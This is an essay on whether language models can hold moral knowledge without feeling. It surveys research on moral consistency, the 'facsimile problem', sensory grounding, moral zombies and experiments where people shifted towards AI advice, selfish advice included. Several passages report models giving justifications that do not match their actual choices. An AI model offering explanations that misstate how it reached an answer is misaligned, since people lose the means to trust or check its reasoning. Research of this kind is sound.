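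Studies of how consistent language models' moral judgements are have had mixed results. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises several. In one from 2024, by Yuan and others, leading models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Another 2024 study, by Nunes and others, compared the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgements of particular acts. The values accounted for 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in the judgements, compared with 17 to 38 per cent in people. People are not very consistent by this measure either, but these models were less so.

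Models can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. According to MINT Lab, Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 87 per cent. These two can't both be good judges of the same quarrels, although the combined verdicts of all seven models came close to the users' consensus.

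The quality of reasons is harder to score. MoReBench, a 2025 test, marks a model's reasoning against criteria written by experts. MINT Lab reports that models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. This may be because feedback taught them to avoid harmful answers more thoroughly than it taught them to argue. A model may also imitate the form of a good reason, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses as the "facsimile problem".

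Kilov and Lazar worked on both the experiments and the survey, and MINT Lab is their own group. It is plausible that ordinary tests make the models look better than they are, but this view has less independent support than three separate publications might suggest.

### Seriousness and trust

Helen's letter also conveyed how serious the fraud was and how to spot the next borrower like Martin. The tests above provide less evidence about whether models pick up these things. Kilov and colleagues did ask models to weight the features of each case by dividing 100 points among them, and the results resembled those for noticing. On the published cases, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the human answers. On the new ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse. But weighting features within one story is different from comparing one harm with another, as Helen did with the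 fraud and the burglary. A direct test would be to ask people who have suffered two different harms which was worse, and see whether a model could predict their answers from a plain description of each harm.

To test what a model has learned about trust, researchers could show it messages a borrower sent before anyone knew whether he would repay a loan, and ask how likely he was to repay it. They could ask the same question of people who had been cheated and people who hadn't. The messages would have to be private and never posted online, because otherwise the model's training data might include the outcome.

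The way people write about betrayal could make this test hard for a model. They usually write once they know what happened, and they pick out the signs that now seem telling, as Helen did when she warned Joan that Martin would ask after her mother. Like the writers of test cases, they leave out the clutter. They also have little reason to write about a friend who asked after their mother, borrowed some money and paid it back. A model that learned mainly from such accounts might be too suspicious of friendly borrowers and still miss a dishonest one whose methods nobody had described.

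## Could a language model have moral knowledge without feeling?

Suppose someone removes the burglary comparison from Helen's letter and gives the rest to a language model, along with a report of the burglary. The model correctly predicts that Helen would call the fraud worse. It may have learned only what people tend to say about frauds and burglaries, or it may know, as Joan does, that the fraud was worse. Nobody has settled whether current models feel anything, so this section assumes for the sake of argument that they don't.

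### An argument from testimony

The case for saying that the model could know this has four steps:

1. Emotions taught some people moral truths, for example about how bad it is when an old friend cheats you.
2. Some of these people wrote down what they had learned.
3. Someone who learns a moral truth from a reliable person's word can know it, even if she has never felt what that person felt.
4. A language model learns from these people's writing, and could do so reliably.

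If all four are true, a model could know some of these truths without feeling anything.

The first step matters less than it seems to. If rationalists are right and people work out moral truths by reasoning, they can still write those truths down, and a reader without feelings faces one less obstacle. The second step is clearly true of verdicts and grounds, and partly true of weight. McGrath and the optimists accept the third step and Hills allows it, but pessimists who think testimony can't make moral knowledge available will reject it. Most of the new difficulties concern the fourth step.

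### Does a model believe anything or take anyone's word?

Knowing something requires believing it. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, Bell (2026) presumes that current systems have no genuine mental states, though he accepts that nobody can be certain. If he is right, a language model has no beliefs and therefore no moral knowledge. It can't strictly testify either, since testimony is usually thought to require an intention to communicate. Bell suggests that philosophers reason about such systems as if they were human speakers, without supposing that they are.

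Functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, are more open to the idea that a model has beliefs. Suppose a model has an internal state corresponding to "Martin invented the operation". If that state affects what the model outputs about lending him money, calling the police and sending his daughter a get-well card, it does much of what the same belief does in Joan. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites work by Templeton and others, who changed a model's behaviour dramatically by intervening on such states. This is some evidence that the states affect what the model does, though a critic of functionalism won't think that is enough to make them beliefs.

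If Bell's presumption is right, the model doesn't know that Martin wronged Helen, but it doesn't know that Paris is in France either, so the obstacle would have nothing to do with morality or feeling. The argument would still support a weaker conclusion, that a model can pass moral knowledge from people who have it to people who don't, much as Lackey's creationist teacher passes on biology she doesn't believe.

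The other doubt is whether predicting text counts as taking someone's word. Joan takes Helen's word when she believes there was no operation because Helen says so. But training adjusts a model to predict Martin's lies as accurately as Helen's complaints. A model that had learned only to predict would be like Feigl's Martian, who knows what humans will say at a ceremony but may have no view about whether they are right.

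But predicting text well may require keeping track of facts as well as who says what. In a long story about a fraud, what the characters write next depends on what really happened, so a model that keeps track of this will predict better. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes how a thinker whose only source of information is language could similarly notice patterns in the sentences it received and infer what sort of world would produce them. This resembles the reductionist account of testimony, on which a hearer needs evidence that what people say is reliable.

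The comparison with human testimony may fit best when a model is being used, rather than trained. When Joan gives a model Helen's letter and asks what to do, its answer will normally treat the letter as true. That is closer to taking Helen's word than anything that happened in training.

### Errors and disagreements in the text

Writing could pass on moral knowledge even though people have written a great deal that is morally false, including defences of slavery. If 101 people consider a moral question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A reader who went by the majority would therefore be far more reliable than any one of the writers.

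By the same arithmetic, if a shared prejudice reduces each writer's chance of being right to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. If 100 of the writers just copied the first, the reader's chance of getting the right answer is back to 60 per cent, however much text there is. People also have unequal opportunities to write. Those who suffer a wrong may be too poor, too frightened or too young to publish anything about it, while those who commit it may write at length about why it is harmless.

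To predict text well, a model has to learn that a pamphlet defending slavery continues differently from a memoir by someone who escaped it, so it can produce both views, not just the majority's. Which one it gives depends heavily on later training, when raters and companies decide which answers they prefer. The chain from Helen to Joan therefore also runs through people who may never have thought about loans between friends. They can correct errors in the text if they recognise good moral answers, but if they merely like answers that sound kind, the model could end up right by luck.

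Williamson's safety condition, that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong, helps distinguish knowledge from luck. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers have found that some models give opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether it is multiple choice or asks for a brief reply in the model's own words. A model whose answer depends on the format could easily have been wrong, so even its correct answer isn't knowledge. This objection applies only to questions where the answer changes, so it doesn't count against a model's knowing whether Martin may invent a child's operation if its answer stays the same however anyone asks.

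### The facsimile problem

Haas and others, including researchers at Google DeepMind and the philosopher Joshua May, cite that finding, which other researchers had made, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Good performance may only be a copy of competence, which they call the facsimile problem.

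Later papers describe the problem in different ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that nothing in a model's design guarantees that the process that produces a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* adds that a model's words may not reflect any stable commitments.

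These are serious problems for anyone who credits models with moral understanding, but reproducing what one has learned is less of a problem for testimonial knowledge. When Joan says that Martin wronged Helen, she is repeating what Helen told her, but she still knows it. The facsimile problem shows that we can't infer understanding from fluent moral prose. It leaves open whether a model knows moral verdicts second-hand, as people often do.

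None of Hills's six abilities requires feeling, so on her account whether a model has moral understanding depends on how it performs, provided that it can judge anything at all. But her test requires some cases that are new to the person taking it. Eleanor's friend told her about meat but not about eggs, whereas a model has probably been trained on text about meat, eggs, leather and mussels. May and his co-authors therefore want cases that could not have been in any model's training data, and one of their examples involves an odd family relationship created by artificial insemination.

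They also want tests that vary the details of each case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when only the day changes. This is a good test of whether a model responds to the right reasons. It can't be the only one, because customs differ between cultures and the researchers don't claim to know which verdict is correct everywhere. May doesn't think current models have moral competence, but says future ones might.

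Asking models to explain themselves is a weaker test. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the explanations of 13 models with the stages through which people's moral reasoning is supposed to develop. Nearly all the explanations used the language of the two highest stages, roughly the opposite of the pattern in people. Some models gave justifications that didn't match their choices. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models pick up the style of mature reasoning in the training meant to align them with human values, but notes that its evidence for this cause is only correlational. People also give reasons that don't explain their choices, as Haidt's subjects may have done, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model understands less than they do.

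*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic, and argues that recent papers have overstated how badly models do. It divides moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these against each other, and recommending something reasonable that fits the result. If the paper is right, models may already meet much of Hills's standard. However, Hills's list doesn't include identifying the relevant facts, which matters most when nobody has told Joan that the operation is a lie.

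### Thinking without senses

Some critics think a language model can't understand anything, because it has never seen or touched what its words describe. As Chalmers states their argument, genuine thought requires senses, and language models have none, so they lack genuine thought. He denies that genuine thought requires senses.

Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. The medieval philosopher Avicenna similarly described a man created floating in empty space who feels nothing, not even his own limbs, but is still aware that he exists. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could at least do arithmetic, and perhaps prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could also think about itself, and about causes and laws. Some psychologists hold that every human concept has a sensory basis, but Chalmers thinks the evidence shows only that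 some do. Even if all human concepts had a sensory basis, it wouldn't follow that the concepts of every possible thinker must have one.

If we give the pure thinker language, it could also learn about scientific laws and historical events from other people. It could even think about Barack Obama, because a chain of speakers would connect its use of the word "Obama" to the man. But Chalmers thinks it couldn't fully possess concepts such as "red", "loud" and "painful". Like Mary in her room, it would use the words correctly because other people know what they mean.

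Chalmers does not claim that language models can think, but his argument suggests which parts of Helen's letter they would understand if they can. A model might understand "He had told the same story to two other people" about as well as Joan does, because it involves no particular sensation. The model would only partly understand "I felt sick for weeks".

Someone can know things using a concept they only partly grasp. A woman who can't tell an elm from a beech can learn from a tree surgeon that the elm in her garden is diseased. But a model that feels nothing would have only a partial grasp of anything bad. Before she was burned, Mary could at least think of burns as much worse than boredom. The model has never been bored or had any other bad experience from which to extend the idea.

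On Chalmers's account, the model's word "bad" could still refer to what people mean by it, since it traces back to people who have been in pain. The model could also know which harms are worse than others. Chalmers mentions studies by Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text about colours arranges them in almost the same pattern as a model that has also learned from images. A model might likewise rank harms correctly, and so know that the fraud was worse than the burglary in roughly the way someone blind from birth knows that red is closer to orange than to green. Someone who thinks that knowing what "bad" means requires having minded something will deny that the model knows this, and training it on images as well wouldn't change her mind, because the model still wouldn't have felt pain.

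### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz is one of the philosophers who would deny that a language model could have moral knowledge without feeling. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she says she thinks neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because neither have felt pleasure or pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.

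In one of Véliz's examples, someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the person's reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. She doesn't think people need to have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but she thinks they need some experience of pain and pleasure. That experience serves as an "internal moral lab" in which they imagine what an act would do to somebody and flinch or smile at the result. She thinks that for an AI that feels nothing, values could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its importance.

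Véliz conflates understanding that a crushed foot hurts with caring that it does, but it is possible to understand that it hurts without caring. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. If Hume is right, an unfeeling model would lack moral motivation, but it wouldn't follow that it lacked moral knowledge.

Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence, saying that they can talk about moral arguments but cannot appreciate morality because they lack feeling. But prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were no worse at picking out moral wrongs than those with lower scores, so some psychopaths may have moral knowledge and lack only the motivation to act on it.

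Part of her case concerns an older kind of program. She imagines a programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. The machine then refuses to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will always be another case he hasn't thought of. A language model doesn't depend on a list of exceptions, because its training text includes many people explaining why a crying child should have the injection anyway. But raters' approval is also only a substitute for being right, and a model trained to get it may fail where the two differ.

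Véliz's argument is strongest on responsibility. It makes no sense to lock up a program that doesn't value its freedom, and she fears that blaming algorithms will let their designers escape blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats responsibility, motivation and concern for others as parts of moral competence in a strong sense, and concludes that current models lack it. *Artificial Persons* instead bases agency on what the philosopher John Rawls called a moral power, the capacity to form judgements and limit one's actions in light of moral norms. It argues that there is no conceptual bar to an AI having this capacity, but doesn't claim that any current system does. It separates the capacity from what people share with animals, which presumably includes feeling pain.

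### What would the missing feeling change?

Callahan's account of moral understanding and the emotional theory that used the Holocaust as its example both define understanding in a way that requires feeling. On either account, a model that feels nothing can't fully understand why Martin's fraud was wrong, whatever answers it gives. A more useful question is how such a model would probably behave differently from one that felt as people do.

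A language model without feelings might be worse at discovering new moral truths. If Hutton is right that Fred would have remained a utilitarian without his horror, such a model can learn that slavery is wrong from people who were horrified by it, but it couldn't have been the first to discover this. It would depend on people to notice wrongs that its training text still treats as normal.

Researchers could look into this by training a model only on text written before a certain practice was widely condemned, removing the few early protests but keeping plain descriptions of what the practice did to people. They would then ask the model whether the practice was acceptable. If the model condemned it, Hutton's view would be harder to defend, because the model could apparently reach that judgment by reasoning from what people had already said about other cases. If the model accepted the practice,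 we would learn less, since most people at the time had feelings and accepted it too.

An unfeeling model might also miss harms that nobody has named. The patients who couldn't feel pain underrated the injuries in silent clips, even though they could draw on their own fear and grief. A model given only a hospital's appointment records might not notice that one patient waited nine hours in agony, because the records list only the times. But it might check records as carefully at the end of the day as at the beginning, which a tired and upset nurse may not do.

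Motivation is the hardest to predict. Training can make a model refuse to help with a fraud without making it care about the victims, and most of the time Joan couldn't tell the difference. It would matter in a situation the training didn't cover. Someone who cares about Helen will look for ways to help her that nobody has suggested, and keep looking if the first one fails. The nurse who no longer feels much on the burns ward does this too, because she believes her patients' pain matters. But she once felt a great deal, and Hume would say that some quieter feeling still moves her. Nobody knows whether such a belief could motivate something that had never cared about anything.

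### Can people learn from such an adviser?

Even if a model knows nothing, Joan might gain moral knowledge by using it. She could defer to the model as an authority, or it could inspire her to see something for herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) draw this distinction in *Rage against the authority machines*. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers to him, but if he points at the window and she looks, he has inspired her.

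Inspiration works even when the speaker has no knowledge to pass on. Sonja, a biologist, and Rahij have a running joke of telling each other that the statistics in their new papers are a mess. One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks back over her draft and realises there really is a mistake. She has learned something from a remark that neither of them believed. Similarly, a model could ask Joan whether Martin has mentioned which hospital his daughter is in. If the question makes Joan wonder why he never has, it doesn't matter whether the model believes, knows or feels anything.

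Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think designers should build AI moral advisers to inspire users, and they favour "Socratic" ones that question them instead of telling them what to do. They worry that people who always follow an adviser will lose the ability to judge for themselves, as people who rely on satellite navigation lose some of their sense of direction. Someone who had followed one for years would be no better a person if it stopped working. This is close to Howell's worry about Google Morals, but it also applies to an adviser that makes mistakes.

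*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to advice. All the participants lived in the UK, and all the advice came from the model GPT-4o. The dilemmas were about everyday selfishness. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Some thought it came from ChatGPT, and others from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale running from the selfish option to the generous one. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but his advice did not influence them more.

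In the second, 490 people answered a dilemma, talked to an experimental "AdviceAI", read its recommendation, and answered the dilemma again. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and to keep at least three kinds of potted plant. These people rated its advice very low. But when it later gave sensible-sounding selfish advice about the dilemma, they moved about 18 points towards the selfish option, as did people who had seen only good advice from it.

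People who judge advice by its reasons are entitled to ignore the adviser's record, because even a fool can make a good argument. Ignoring it looks like a mistake because the earlier calculations about Anna showed that Joan should pay attention to an adviser's record.

The third experiment tested whether the reasons were what persuaded people. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. One group also got the earlier reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a neutral summary of the dilemma instead of reasons. A third got absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated. People who got the summary moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that people who got the earlier reasons moved about 10, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. People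 who got absurd reasons moved about 7 points in the generous direction.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, whether or not it gives them a good reason. Krügel and others, who used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, also found that ChatGPT's advice was no more persuasive with a short justification.

The evidence for deference isn't conclusive. The neutral summary reminded people that the laptop would fetch $300 online, which is the main reason for selling it there. A participant who had first thought about the promise may have reconsidered and decided for himself that the money mattered more. In Fletcher's terms, that would be indirect reliance, which nobody objects to. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from good reasons. A better test would use a dilemma in which the deciding reason isn't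 obvious, so that people who heard only the recommendation couldn't easily work it out themselves.

People may also resist advice because they think a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with justifications they attributed to a model, regardless of who had written them. This seems to conflict with the first laptop experiment, in which the label made no difference. But Garcia's participants had to guess the source, and some may have decided that a machine wrote a justification because they disliked it.

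If people tend to accept any advice that seems good enough, adding reasons to a verdict won't be enough to make them think. This is a reason to prefer advisers that ask questions first, as Kant recommended to teachers of ethics. But questions can only help a person as far as his own judgement allows. Peter, who can't see why the lodger is sexist, may answer many thoughtful questions and still conclude that the man is charming. He needs an adviser to tell him that the lodger is sexist, and grounds for trusting that adviser.

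Joan is easier to help. She can show a model Martin's messages and learn from its reply that he has never named the hospital. Then she can ring him and ask.
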